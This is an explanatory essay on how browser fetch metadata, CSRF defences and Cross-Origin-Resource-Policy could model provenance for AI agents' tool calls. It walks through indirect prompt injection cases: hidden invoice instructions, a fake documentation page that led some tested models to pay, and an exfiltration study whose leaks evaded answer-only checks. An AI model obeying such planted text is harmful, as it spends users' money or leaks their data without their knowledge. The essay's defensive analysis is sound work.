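# Fetch metadata and cross-origin resource policy as a model for declaring where AI agents' tool calls come from

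## What do forged web requests and hijacked AI agents have in common?

Fetch metadata is a small group of headers that web browsers attach to requests to describe the relationship between the page that caused a request and the server that receives it. A server can use these headers to refuse requests that a hostile website has forged in a visitor's name. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, has a comparable weakness. Text that it reads in an email or on a web page can lead it to act for whoever wrote the text. Agents have no equivalent of fetch metadata in general use, so a bank or mail provider that receives an agent's request gets no standard statement of what prompted it. Whether fetch metadata could serve as a model for agents depends on how similar the two problems are.

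### Origins, sites and cookies

A browser handles pages from many parties at once and uses their origins to decide which pages may access which data. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. MDN's *Fetch metadata*, a guide for web developers, explains that a site is broader, consisting of the scheme and the registrable domain, the part of the name that an owner registers. So books.example.org and login.example.org are two origins on one site. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin generally cannot read data that belongs to another, but it can still send requests there. Browsers still let pages embed images from other servers and submit forms to them because so much of the web relies on it.

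Cookies are the other half of the problem. After a customer signs in, a web server gives her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that holds a random session number. The browser automatically attaches the cookie to later requests to that server, which uses the number to find her account. Unless the website has asked for something stricter, the browser does this no matter whose page triggered the request.

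### A forged bank transfer

Cross-site request forgery, or CSRF, exploits the two together. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* uses a bank transfer as its example. A customer signs in to her bank and, while still signed in, visits a page that an attacker controls. The page contains a form addressed to the bank's transfer function, with hidden fields that give the recipient as "attacker" and the amount as 1000. A script submits the form as soon as the page loads, without the customer clicking anything. Because the request is going to the bank, the browser attaches the bank's cookie. The bank's server matches the cookie to a live session and moves the money. If the bank accepts transfers through plain web addresses, the attacker doesn't need the script, because an image tag pointing at the right address makes the browser send the request when it tries to load the picture.

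If the customer had filled in the bank's own form, the request would have gone to the same address as the forged one, with the same kind of fields and the same cookie. Everything the server checks is genuine in both cases. Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, trace the flaw to what websites authenticate. A cookie shows that a request came from a certain customer's browser, but the site takes this as proof that the customer wanted it. Other credentials that the browser supplies automatically fail in the same way, including stored passwords, client certificates and recognition by IP address.

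Zeller and Felten surveyed about ten popular websites and described serious flaws on four. At ING Direct, a large American savings bank, a hostile page could open a new account in the customer's name, add the attacker as a payee and transfer money to him, simply by imitating in order the requests that the bank's own pages would have produced. The encrypted connection was no obstacle, since the customer's own browser did the sending. (The bank has since fixed the flaw.)

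MDN lists three conditions for a request forgery attack: the request changes something on the server, the server relies on cookies alone to validate it, and the attacker can predict every parameter. A site can defend itself by putting an unpredictable token in its own forms, or by checking the Sec-Fetch headers, which carry the fetch metadata. It can also use the SameSite cookie setting, which stops browsers from sending cookies with some cross-site requests. MDN treats SameSite as only a second layer of defense, partly because it doesn't protect a site's subdomains from each other.

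### How planted text hijacks an agent

In an AI agent, the model takes in text, called its context, and produces more text. It cannot send an email or move money by itself. The agent host is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the context, passes it to the model and checks the output for a tool call, which is a structured request to read data or take an action. The host carries out the call, often by contacting an outside service such as a mail provider or a bank, and adds the result to the context for the next round. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this as a repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. The calls that matter most for security are state-changing calls, which alter something outside the agent or send data out.

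Suppose Ana asks her agent to read her mail and pay her plumber's invoice. The host puts her request into the context, along with a list of tools and instructions from the operator, the company that runs the agent. The model proposes a call to fetch recent mail, and the host makes the call with Ana's credentials, then copies the text of a dozen messages into the context. One contains the invoice. In another, a stranger has written in white type on a white background that the plumber's bank details have changed and that any assistant handling the invoice must pay the account given below. The model proposes paying the invoiced amount to that account, and the host sends the payment order to Ana's bank, again with her credentials. The bank receives a well-formed order with valid authorisation, just as it would have if the model had used the plumber's account number.

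This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to make the agent act for him. In the direct form, a hostile user types the instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration of the indirect form in 2023. The indirect form works through untrusted content, meaning text or images that neither the user nor the operator wrote or vouched for. Most of an inbox is untrusted content. This is a problem because it includes the plumber's real invoice, which Ana does want the agent to act on.

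Criminals have started trying this. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign, close to Ana's case, that the email security company Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The messages carried fake invoices for around $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. Invisible characters in the body contained an instruction for any email agent that processed the message to forward it and its PDF to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The attackers wanted the agent to route the invoice and someone else to pay it. When Sublime tried the messages on several models, some never surfaced the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it.

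Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a scam in which a fake documentation page for a Python library carried hidden text telling coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler, a security company, built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and 4 of the 26 models it tried in that agent paid. The four were two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. Zscaler also sells protection against such attacks, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often the agents people use now would pay. But the test does show that text on a page can be enough to trigger a payment.

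The user may notice nothing, either, because an agent can leak a secret and still return a good summary of a web page. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had an agent summarise web pages that contained an instruction to send out a secret from the agent's context. Over 480 runs, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time, and 95% of the successful attacks got past checks that looked only at the agent's final answer. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers left the secret in plain view, so a stronger agent would probably leak less often.

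### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this pattern a name before the web existed. It tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated customers' code into runnable programs, kept usage statistics in a system directory, and staff had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, found that it did, and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

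Hardy looked for the faulty piece of code and could not find one. The compiler needed its licence, and customers had good reasons to send output to other directories. But the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's permissions, and had "no way to keep them apart". When it asked to open a file, its request did not show which authority it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler specify which, so that a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. This repair soon became clumsy because some programs needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to favour capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. Still, the repair resembles fetch metadata, because in both cases the program making a request adds information about the authority or context behind the request, and the recipient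 decides how to respond.

A browser is a deputy in Hardy's sense, and Zeller and Felten give "Confused Deputy attacks" as another name for CSRF. In browsers with built-in agents, the old and new attacks are nearly the same. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 account by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that these browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies for the agent's requests. The testers planted instructions for the agent to open a page on a service where the user was signed in, find the user's name there and open a link containing it. They call this "functionally identical to a CSRF attack". It is arguably worse, because the same-origin policy keeps a web page that forges a request from reading the reply, whereas the agent read the reply and sent the user's name to the attacker.

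| Role | Hardy's compiler | Forged bank transfer | Ana's hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier of the unwanted instruction | File name from a customer | Hidden form on a hostile page | Planted text in an email |
| Deputy | Compiler | Browser | Agent host |
| Authority it misuses | Licence over the system directory | The bank's session cookie | Ana's credentials |
| Party that checks and acts | Operating system | The bank's server | The service, here Ana's bank |
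| What turns the instruction into a request | Fixed program code | Fixed rules for forms, images and scripts | The model, from everything in its context |

The model, in the bottom row, has no clean counterpart. When the hostile form is submitted, the browser has a record of which page contained it and needs only a way to pass that record on. A model produces no such record. It receives Ana's request, the plumber's invoice and the stranger's paragraph as one run of text, and nothing in the resulting payment call shows which of them supplied the account number. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the vulnerability to this mixing, in which applications have no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Lan and colleagues argue that an agent also differs from the classic deputy because the doubt is over what the user intended, rather than which party the deputy is serving.

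Specialists disagree about how new this makes the problem. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes prompt injection as a modern form of older flaws such as SQL injection, where text from a web form ends up running as a database command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls that comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a database can keep commands and data strictly apart, while a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such separation to enforce. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk developers can reduce but not remove, and he wants the main safeguards in ordinary software that limits what the system can do. Most of the models in Zscaler's test refused to pay, but a model that resists one hidden paragraph may still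 obey the next, so a bank cannot base a rule on the model's resistance.

Ordinary permission checks stop some of these attacks. Quarkslab, another security company, built a demonstration medical assistant and got it to print another patient's records with a comment hidden in a research page. Checking that the records belonged to the signed-in patient stopped the attack, and Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorisation problem, not an AI problem. That holds for the medical assistant, where the user had no right to the data. Ana, however, may pay anyone she likes from her own account, so payments to the stranger and the plumber would both pass a check on her permissions.

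Like the bank that received the forged form, her bank therefore receives a request in which every credential is valid and nothing shows what prompted it. The agent host has at least some of the missing information, since it fetched the emails and put them into the context itself. Could it send the bank enough of that information for the bank to refuse the payment?

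## How does a browser tell a server where a request came from?

When a web page causes a request, the browser can identify the page because it loaded the page and is running its scripts. Fetch metadata passes some of this information to the server in four short headers. *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025) defines these headers. It is still a working draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, but all the major browsers implement it. One of its examples is a bank's "Transfer all my money" function. No legitimate page would call that function from an image tag, so the bank's server should be able to reject such a request before it reaches the banking software.

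### The four headers

Sec-Fetch-Site is the header that matters most for forged requests. It describes the relationship between the origin that caused the request, called the initiator, and the server that receives it. There are four possible values:

- `same-origin`: the initiator and the server have the same origin.
- `same-site`: they have different origins on one site, such as two subdomains of the same bank.
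- `cross-site`: they belong to different sites.
- `none`: no site caused the request, for example because the user typed the address or clicked a bookmark.

A bank that receives `cross-site` in the header learns from it that the request started on another site, but not which one.

Sec-Fetch-Mode and Sec-Fetch-Dest describe the kind of request. The mode is `navigate` when the browser is moving to a new document, and usually `no-cors` when a page embeds an image, script or stylesheet. It is `cors` when a script tries to read a response that may come from another origin, which needs that server's permission. The remaining modes are `same-origin` and `websocket`. The destination is what the browser will use the response for, such as `image`, `script`, `iframe` or, for a whole page, `document`. Requests that scripts make directly usually have the destination `empty`. Lock lists 23 destinations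 in *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers*. The browser sends Sec-Fetch-User only for navigations triggered by a user action such as a click, always with the value `?1`, meaning "true".

To the forged bank transfer, the browser would add these lines:

```
Sec-Fetch-Site: cross-site
Sec-Fetch-Mode: navigate
Sec-Fetch-Dest: document
```

The request has no `Sec-Fetch-User` header because nobody clicked. If the customer had submitted the bank's own form, the first line would read `same-origin` and a fourth line would read `Sec-Fetch-User: ?1`. The bank can use these differences to tell the two requests apart.

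An earlier design put everything into one header containing a small dictionary. The W3C group split it into separate headers, each containing a single word, partly because short repeated values compress better.

### Working out the value of Sec-Fetch-Site

The browser follows a fixed procedure for every request:

1. It checks that the target address is "potentially trustworthy", which in practice mostly means HTTPS or the user's own machine. If it isn't, the browser sends none of the four headers.
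2. It provisionally sets the value to `same-origin`.
3. If the request is a navigation that the user caused through the browser itself, it changes the value to `none` and stops.
4. Otherwise it takes every address in the request's history, from the first one requested to the current one, and compares each with the initiator's origin. An address with the same origin leaves the value alone. One with a different origin on the same site lowers it to `same-site`. One on another site lowers it to `cross-site`, and the browser stops comparing.

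The history in step 4 can contain several addresses because of redirects, which are responses that send the browser to another address. In the draft's example, a page on example.com requests an address on the same origin, so the first request carries `same-origin`. If the server redirects it to subdomain.example.com, the next request carries `same-site`, and a further redirect to example.net changes the value to `cross-site`. If example.net then redirects back to example.com, the value stays at `cross-site` even though the page and the final target have the same origin, because later redirects can't raise the value once it has been lowered.

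For example, suppose a bank hosts a customer forum on its main origin and lets people post images. An attacker posts an image whose address is on his own server, which redirects the browser to the bank's transfer function. If the browser compared only the forum page's origin with the final address, it would label the request `same-origin`. But the attacker's server chose that address, so the bank should treat the request as coming from the attacker.

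The value `none` is meant to mark navigations that a web page cannot control, unlike links and form submissions. The draft describes the wording it borrows for this distinction as "somewhat poorly defined", and each browser maker has to decide which of its own buttons and menus count. The draft lets servers treat `none` as trusted, since it reflects what the user directly intended. It also suggests that browsers keep `none` through redirects, so that a short link pasted into the address bar still works. If a user pastes a short link from a stranger's message, the request therefore also carries `none`, because the browser can detect that the user entered the address but not who composed it.

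The draft also covers requests from browser extensions, which act for the user but are not web pages. It suggests that the browser send `cross-site` when the extension has no permission for the address it is requesting, and says the browser may send `same-origin` when it does.

### Why forging the headers gains an attacker nothing

The headers would be useless if a hostile page could write them itself. Scripts can add many headers to their requests, but browsers reserve every name that begins with "Sec-" for their own use. The standard calls these forbidden request headers. A script on the attacker's page therefore can't replace `cross-site` with `same-origin` or remove the header.

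This rule does not apply outside a browser. Anyone can use curl, a command-line tool for sending web requests, to send a bank the line `Sec-Fetch-Site: same-origin`. According to proposed wording for the Fetch Standard that West circulated in 2025, the `Sec-` prefix gives a server some assurance only where an honest browser must have produced the request, and other programs, including malicious browsers, can send any value.

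Headers forged outside a browser do not matter for request forgery, because the attacker's program lacks the victim's cookie. Grudl makes this point in *A Quarter Century of CSRF. Now the Browser Finally Handles It*, when explaining why Nette, the web framework he created, now relies on the headers. If curl sends a bank a request with perfect headers but no cookie, the bank treats the sender as someone who has not signed in. The attacker needs the victim's browser because it has the cookie, and that browser reports the initiator truthfully. Valsorda (2025), in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, similarly limits the aim of any such defence to identifying, with the browser's help, authenticated requests started by untrusted sources. An attacker who had stolen the cookie would not need forgery, since he could make the transfer himself as the customer.

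### A policy and five requests

The server uses a resource isolation policy to refuse requests from other sites unless they are of an expected kind. The version below follows the one Weichselbaum recommends, based on Google's experience, in *Protect your resources from web attacks with Fetch Metadata*. The server applies the rules in order and stops at the first one that matches the request.

```
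Rule 1  no Sec-Fetch-Site header                      -> accept
Rule 2  Site is same-origin, same-site or none        -> accept
Rule 3  Mode is navigate, and the method is GET,
        and Dest is neither object nor embed          -> accept
Rule 4  path is on the list of exempt endpoints       -> accept
Rule 5  anything else                                 -> refuse
```

Browsers use the GET method to fetch something, such as the page behind a link. Forms that change something normally use POST. Rule 3 excludes two old HTML tags that embed outside content but send their requests as navigations. Rule 4 is for endpoints (server addresses that accept requests) that other sites have good reason to use, such as public images.

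Here are five requests to an imaginary bank that uses this policy and has not exempted its transfer function.

| Request | Method | Site | Mode | Dest | User | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer submits the bank's own transfer form | POST | same-origin | navigate | document | ?1 | Accept (rule 2) |
| A script on a hostile page submits a hidden transfer form | POST | cross-site | navigate | document | absent | Refuse (rule 5) |
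| An image tag on a hostile page points to the transfer function | GET | cross-site | no-cors | image | absent | Refuse (rule 5) |
| The customer clicks a link to the bank's home page on a news site | GET | cross-site | navigate | document | ?1 | Accept (rule 3) |
| An attacker's own program sends a transfer order | POST | absent | absent | absent | absent | Accept (rule 1) |

The attacker's program passes the policy and then fails the bank's ordinary sign-in check, because it has no cookie.

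Rule 3 keeps links working, but it can also let an attack through. If the bank accepted transfers by GET, a hostile page could send the browser to an address that contained the recipient and the amount. The bank's server would receive a cross-site GET navigation, just as it does when a customer follows a link from a news site, and would accept it. The policy therefore protects the bank only if GET requests never change anything.

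Developers disagree about rule 2. Weichselbaum's version accepts requests from the whole site, including every subdomain. Valsorda objects that an attacker may find it much easier to plant a script in an old marketing blog than in the administration panel on the same site. The programming language Go has a stricter built-in check, based on Valsorda's research (Go source code, 2025). GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests always pass, since they are not supposed to change anything. Any other request that carries Sec-Fetch-Site must have the value `same-origin` or `none`, unless the developer has made an exception. Go also rejects values it doesn't recognise, although the W3C draft advises servers to ignore a header with an invalid value.

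Go's check is more lenient about reading. It would let the image request in the table through, because the method is GET. Weichselbaum's policy blocks that request because it also aims to stop hostile pages from loading a site's private data and inferring its contents from side effects such as response times. (A companion header, Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy, lets a server tell the browser which pages may load its responses.)

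### Requests that arrive without the headers

Rule 1 accepts requests that lack the Fetch Metadata headers, even though the server knows least about them. Weichselbaum included it for compatibility with browsers that did not yet send the headers. Go accepts fewer of these requests. If Sec-Fetch-Site is missing, it looks for the older Origin header, which contains the initiator's full origin, and compares its host with the server's own. It accepts the request if the two match and refuses it if they don't. If both headers are missing, it accepts the request.

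Microsoft's web framework does the same. A comment in the .NET source file *DefaultCsrfProtection.cs* explains that such a request comes from a client other than a browser, and request forgery is an attack on browsers. A draft migration guide, *Adopt automatic CSRF protection in .NET 11* (tdykstra, 2026), says that if a cross-origin request fails from a browser but the same request succeeds from curl, the new protection is probably responsible.

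OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is stricter. According to a copy of its advice in Y-Security's *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet*, it considers a fallback mandatory and recommends that sensitive endpoints treat a missing header as unknown and block the request. This is safer with old browsers, but it also blocks legitimate programs that are not browsers, which could include an agent host calling the bank directly.

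### Comparison with the older defences

Before fetch metadata, the standard defence was the CSRF token, an unpredictable value that a site puts in its own forms and the server expects back with each submission. The same-origin policy keeps a hostile page from reading the bank's page to find the token. Tokens work, but developers have to put one in every form, and Grudl points out that a single forgotten form leaves the site open to attack. In *Automatic CSRF protection based on Fetch Metadata headers*, Lock describes how, in Microsoft's framework, opening a second tab can invalidate the form in the first, and how a website that runs on several servers has to share encryption keys among them. Valsorda notes that tokens also have to be kept secret, because an attacker who obtains a valid one can forge requests again.

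Checking the Origin header requires no changes to forms, but the server must make the comparison, and it may not have its own public address. Large websites often sit behind a proxy, an intermediate server that can change the host name on incoming requests. The host name also doesn't show whether the browser used HTTP or HTTPS. Sometimes the Origin header contains only the word "null", for example after certain redirects, and servers must then treat the request as cross-origin. In Go's test cases, a POST request with a null origin and no Sec-Fetch-Site header should be refused. With Sec-Fetch-Site, the browser has both addresses and has already compared them.

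With SameSite cookies, the browser decides whether to send a cookie with a cross-site request. It never does so if the cookie is marked `Strict`. This is safe but awkward, as MDN explains, because a signed-in user who follows a link from another site will look signed out. The `Lax` setting makes an exception for GET navigations, but some web frameworks let the sender of a GET request have it treated as a POST, which an attacker can exploit. Browser makers tried to apply `Lax` to all cookies by default, but Valsorda judges that this mostly failed because it broke too many sites, especially those where users sign in through another company. Some browsers ended up leaving new cookies unprotected for their first two minutes.

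SameSite removes the customer's credentials from a cross-site request, so it reaches the server as if from an anonymous visitor. Fetch metadata leaves the credentials in place and adds headers describing the request's context, so the bank can accept a cross-site link to its home page, with the customer signed in, and still refuse a cross-site transfer.

### From Google's pilots to web frameworks

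Google designed the headers and tried them on its own products first. Weichselbaum, a security engineer at Google, told The Daily Swig, a security news site, that the pilots were Google Photos, Google Contacts and My Activity. His team began in logging mode, in which the server records the requests it would have refused without refusing them. The logs showed that outside sites were loading some of Google's resources to find out whether a visitor was signed in, and the policy then blocked those requests. Google made the policy the default for new applications built on its core framework and started moving hundreds of existing ones to it. Google (2020) stated in August of that year that the restrictions were active in Photos and several other major products. Weichselbaum reports that most of Google's applications were compatible from the start and few needed exemptions.

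Other sites had less reason to hurry, because the headers protect only users whose browsers send them. Weichselbaum called this a chicken-and-egg problem, with browser makers sometimes waiting for websites to use a feature and websites waiting for browsers to support it. The headers first appeared in 2019, and the problem took about four years to resolve. W3C's compatibility data show support for Sec-Fetch-Site from Chrome 76, Edge 79, Firefox 90 and Safari 16.4. Safari was the last of these to add it, in March 2023. Willison (2025) cites coverage of 94.18% of users worldwide for October 2025, while the OWASP guidance puts coverage above 98%.

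Once Safari also sent the headers, framework developers began to check them. Go added its check to the standard library in version 1.25, in August 2025. Datasette, a data-publishing tool, has dropped tokens in favour of the same approach (*CSRF protection is now header-based*). Microsoft modelled its version closely on Go's. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the .NET 11 preview turned the protection on by default, and Microsoft released the finished version on 10 November 2026. OWASP now recommends framework protection of this kind over anything a developer builds alone. WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, has moved more slowly. A ticket titled *Explore Sec-Fetch Headers as a Core-Supported CSRF Mitigation Mechanism* was still awaiting review six weeks after it was opened.

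It is too early to say that websites can drop tokens. Lock found that MVC and Razor Pages, two widely used parts of Microsoft's framework, still generated and checked tokens in the July preview, and he could find no neat way to turn this off. The draft migration guide advises developers who are unsure to keep both defences. In *A modern approach to preventing CSRF in Go*, Edwards gives "a cautious 'yes'" to the question of whether websites can now do without tokens, provided that certain conditions hold.

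### Known limits

Several of the limits come from how browsers and proxies handle requests. Browsers don't send the headers to ordinary unencrypted HTTP addresses, so a site that still serves some pages that way won't receive them for those pages. Proxies and privacy filters between the browser and the server sometimes strip the headers, which the OWASP guidance calls "problematic, but common". Browsers also load some pages before the user clicks, and these early requests may carry different header values from the real navigation.

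Some legitimate cross-site requests change things on the server. When a customer signs in through another company, that company's page may have to send her browser back to the bank with a POST request. Valsorda concludes that every defence needs a narrow way to make exceptions, and Go gives its version the discouraging name `AddInsecureBypassPattern`. Many sites already publish a list of origins that may read their data, and some let any origin do so. Microsoft's .NET code treats an origin as permitted only if the site lists it specifically and has also agreed to accept the user's credentials from it. The code ignores permission granted to all origins, because letting everyone read a resource is different from letting everyone change it in the user's name.

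A more basic limit is that Sec-Fetch-Site identifies the page that caused a request but not who wrote the content on that page. If an attacker gets his own script to run inside one of the bank's pages (cross-site scripting), his requests arrive as `same-origin` and pass every check in the policy. According to the OWASP guidance, this defeats all defences against request forgery, including tokens. In the earlier forum example, the redirect exposed the attacker because his server was part of the chain. If he had posted an image that pointed straight at the bank's transfer function, the value would have been `same-origin`, and only the rule against GET requests changing data would have protected the customer. Browsers treat everything on a page as the responsibility of the origin that served it, which is acceptable for a bank because it controls most of what appears on its own pages.

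### Conditions for success

The mechanism is small partly because every web request already had a fixed initiator. Either a single page with a single origin causes the request or the user does, and the browser knows which before it sends anything. To set Sec-Fetch-Site, the browser only has to compare addresses. It doesn't have to interpret the page or guess why a script acted as it did.

The server can also trust what the browser reports about the pages it displays, because the browser is separate from those pages and they cannot alter its reports. The server doesn't need a signature or other proof that the headers are genuine, because a program that forges them normally has no cookie to misuse. If such a program could also hold the customer's credentials, the server could no longer rely on the headers without proof.

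Sec-Fetch-Site also has only four possible values, and they mean the same thing on every site. This is why Go and Microsoft could write one rule for everybody, and Microsoft could turn it on for applications whose developers had never heard of it.

Finally, sensitive endpoints receive almost no legitimate cross-site traffic. According to the W3C draft, a site like evil.com is unlikely to make "any legitimate requests whatsoever" to a bank, and Google's applications needed few exemptions. Wrong refusals are therefore rare, so the server can refuse cross-site requests without examining the requested action. A bank that rejects every transfer begun on another site's page will turn away hardly any real customers. Ana's payment to her plumber, however, is legitimate even though it begins with an email from outside.

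## How can a service limit who uses its answers and tools?

Fetch metadata helps a server decide whether to act on a request. Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy (CORP) works in the opposite direction. The server labels its response, and the browser uses the label to decide which pages may receive it. Several proposals for AI agents follow the same pattern, in which a service labels its tools or data and the agent host acts on the labels.

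### Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy

CORP is a response header with three possible values:

- `same-origin`: only pages from the server's own origin may load the response.
- `same-site`: pages from anywhere on the same site may load it.
- `cross-origin`: any page may load it.

The header mainly covers requests in `no-cors` mode, such as those for embedded images. A page may normally show `no-cors` resources to the user but not read them itself, according to proposed text that Farolino quotes in a message about the Fetch Standard.

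Suppose a bank labels its scanned cheques `same-origin`, and a hostile page embeds one with an image tag. Under the Fetch Standard, which the standards group WHATWG maintains, this happens:

1. The browser sends the request to the bank, with the customer's cookie if the cookie's settings allow it.
2. The bank's server processes the request and returns the image with the CORP header.
3. The browser compares the hostile page's origin with the origin of the image's address.
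4. They don't match, so the browser replaces the response with a network error.

By step 3 the server has already carried out the request. *Cross-Origin Resource Policy (CORP) implementation*, a guide for developers, warns that "the actual request is not prevented". If the image tag had pointed to the bank's transfer function, and the bank accepted transfers by GET, the money would have moved before the browser read the header. CORP therefore protects the data in a response but cannot stop an action. To stop the transfer, the bank needs to check the request when it arrives, for example with a resource isolation policy. W3C's *Post-Spectre Web Development* (2021) recommends using both.

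Browsers normally treat a missing or misspelt CORP header as permission. Even a server that sends `same-site` and `same-origin` together gets no protection, because browsers don't recognise the combination.

### Why browsers withhold data that pages cannot read

CORP is needed, even though pages can't read the images they embed, because of Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in early 2018. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. Wrong guesses leave small traces, which a program can measure to work out the contents of memory it has no permission to read.

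In an example from Chromium's *Cross-Origin Read Blocking explainer*, a hostile page contains an image tag that points to secret.json on another site. The browser displays nothing because the file isn't an image, but the file's contents may now be in the memory of the process that runs the attacker's script, and the script can use Spectre to read them. The browser has to block the response before it reaches that process, because the script could read it even if it stayed in memory only briefly. The W3C draft states the general rule that any data entering a process that hosts an origin is "legible to that origin".

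CentralCSP's *CORP vs COEP, two sides of cross-origin isolation* traces the header to a 2012 proposal called From-Origin, which browser developers revived after Spectre. Van Kesteren (2018) was reviewing the text of the new check that June. Browsers also block some responses by default, mainly HTML, XML and JSON files that a page tries to load as something else. XS-Leaks Wiki's *Cross-Origin Read Blocking* (2020) describes CORP as an opt-in protection that extends this default. The scanned cheque needs CORP because it is an image, so the default blocking doesn't stop an image tag from loading it.

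Most servers had no reason to add the CORP header. A second header, Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy (COEP), gives them one by letting a page refuse resources that lack it. MDN's *Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy* lists its values. The default, `unsafe-none`, changes nothing. Under `require-corp`, the page can load a resource from another origin only if that origin has explicitly allowed it, so a missing CORP header counts as `same-origin`. Under `credentialless`, the browser loads resources that lack the CORP header but requests them without cookies, so the responses shouldn't contain a signed-in user's data.

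In return, the page can use shared memory and more precise timers, which browsers restrict because they make Spectre attacks easier. The page must also set a third header, which separates its window from those of other origins. Anyone whose resources are embedded in such pages is under pressure to add the Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy header. http.dev's *Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy* reports that the blocked files are usually from content delivery networks, which host common scripts and images for many sites, and that they stay blocked until the network adds the header.

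CORP cannot name individual partners. If a bank wants to let one other company's site embed the profile pictures of the bank's customers, it has to let every site embed them or switch to `cors` requests, which let it name the permitted origins. The W3C draft notes that a version of the header listing specific origins would avoid this compromise.

### Tools that web pages offer to agents

WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, does let a website list specific origins. It lets a web page offer JavaScript functions to AI agents as tools, so a bank could provide a transfer tool instead of making the agent find the right buttons. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft by editors at Microsoft and Google. It is not a W3C standard or on the path to becoming one. Chrome is testing the interface in an origin trial, which lets websites sign up to try an unfinished feature.

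By default, agents in the browser can use a page's tools, but other websites cannot see or call them. A developer can make exceptions by listing origins in the `exposedTo` option (Chrome for Developers, 2026). For example, a forum could share its comment-posting tool with one trusted partner. The browser applies this restriction before the tool runs, so `exposedTo` can prevent actions as well as protect data.

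However, the list contains websites, and Ana's problem is where her agent's instructions come from. Suppose her agent runs in the browser, reads the stranger's email and then calls the transfer tool on the bank's own page. No other website has called the tool, so `exposedTo` gives the browser no reason to block the call.

Three hints come closer to Ana's case. A developer sets `untrustedContentHint` on a tool that returns text from users or outside sources. `consequentialHint` marks significant or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. `readOnlyHint` marks tools that change nothing. If Ana's webmail set the first hint and her bank set the second, a careful host would have good reason to ask her before paying. But Chrome calls its guidance preliminary, and the host can ignore the hints.

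### Tool annotations in MCP

WebMCP takes its name from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agent hosts to outside tools. In MCP, the server is the program that offers the tools, and the client is the part of the agent host that calls them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach a display title and four hints to each tool.

| Hint | What "true" means | Value if missing |
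|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties, such as websites | true |

Like `require-corp`, these defaults assume the worst about anything without a label. But the Model Context Protocol project acknowledges on its blog that many servers ship without annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes three clients that each use `readOnlyHint` differently, so a service's operator cannot know what effect setting the hint will have. Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel. ChatGPT's developer mode displays a "READ" or "WRITE" badge, and Copilot in the VS Code editor asks the user to confirm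 any call to a tool not marked read-only.

The protocol's designers knew the hints would be hard to rely on. While reviewing the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". They decided to call every annotation a hint and require clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. According to the project's blog, annotations "aren't enforcement", and anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

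Another weakness is that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email search tool is much more dangerous if the agent can also publish web pages. Dumbris adds that `openWorldHint` merges the last two parts of the trifecta, because it covers both tools that read from the web and tools that send data to it.

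### Labels that stay with the session

SEP-1913, a draft Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) by developers at GitHub and OpenAI, would label the data that tools return. SEPs are the usual way to change MCP. According to a summary in *SEP-1862* (Morrow, 2025), a result could carry labels for sensitive data, private data, open-world content and suspected malicious activity, and an attribution recording its source. A search tool could label each result separately. Requests could also carry labels, so the next service would have some information about the data behind a call.

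Dumbris gives three rules for how the labels spread:

- Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall.
- Yes-or-no labels combine by union, so the session has a label if any result had it.
- Attributions accumulate, so the list of sources only grows.

Here is how the rules might work in one of Ana's sessions. The labels are invented for illustration.

| Agent's step | Labels on the result | Labels on the session afterwards |
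|---|---|---|
| Reads Ana's mail | Medium sensitivity, private, open-world; from the mail provider | Medium sensitivity, private, open-world; from the mail provider |
| Looks up the plumber's opening hours | Low sensitivity, open-world; from the plumber's website | Medium sensitivity, private, open-world; from the mail provider and the plumber's website |
| Checks her bank balance | High sensitivity, private; from the bank | High sensitivity, private, open-world; from all three |

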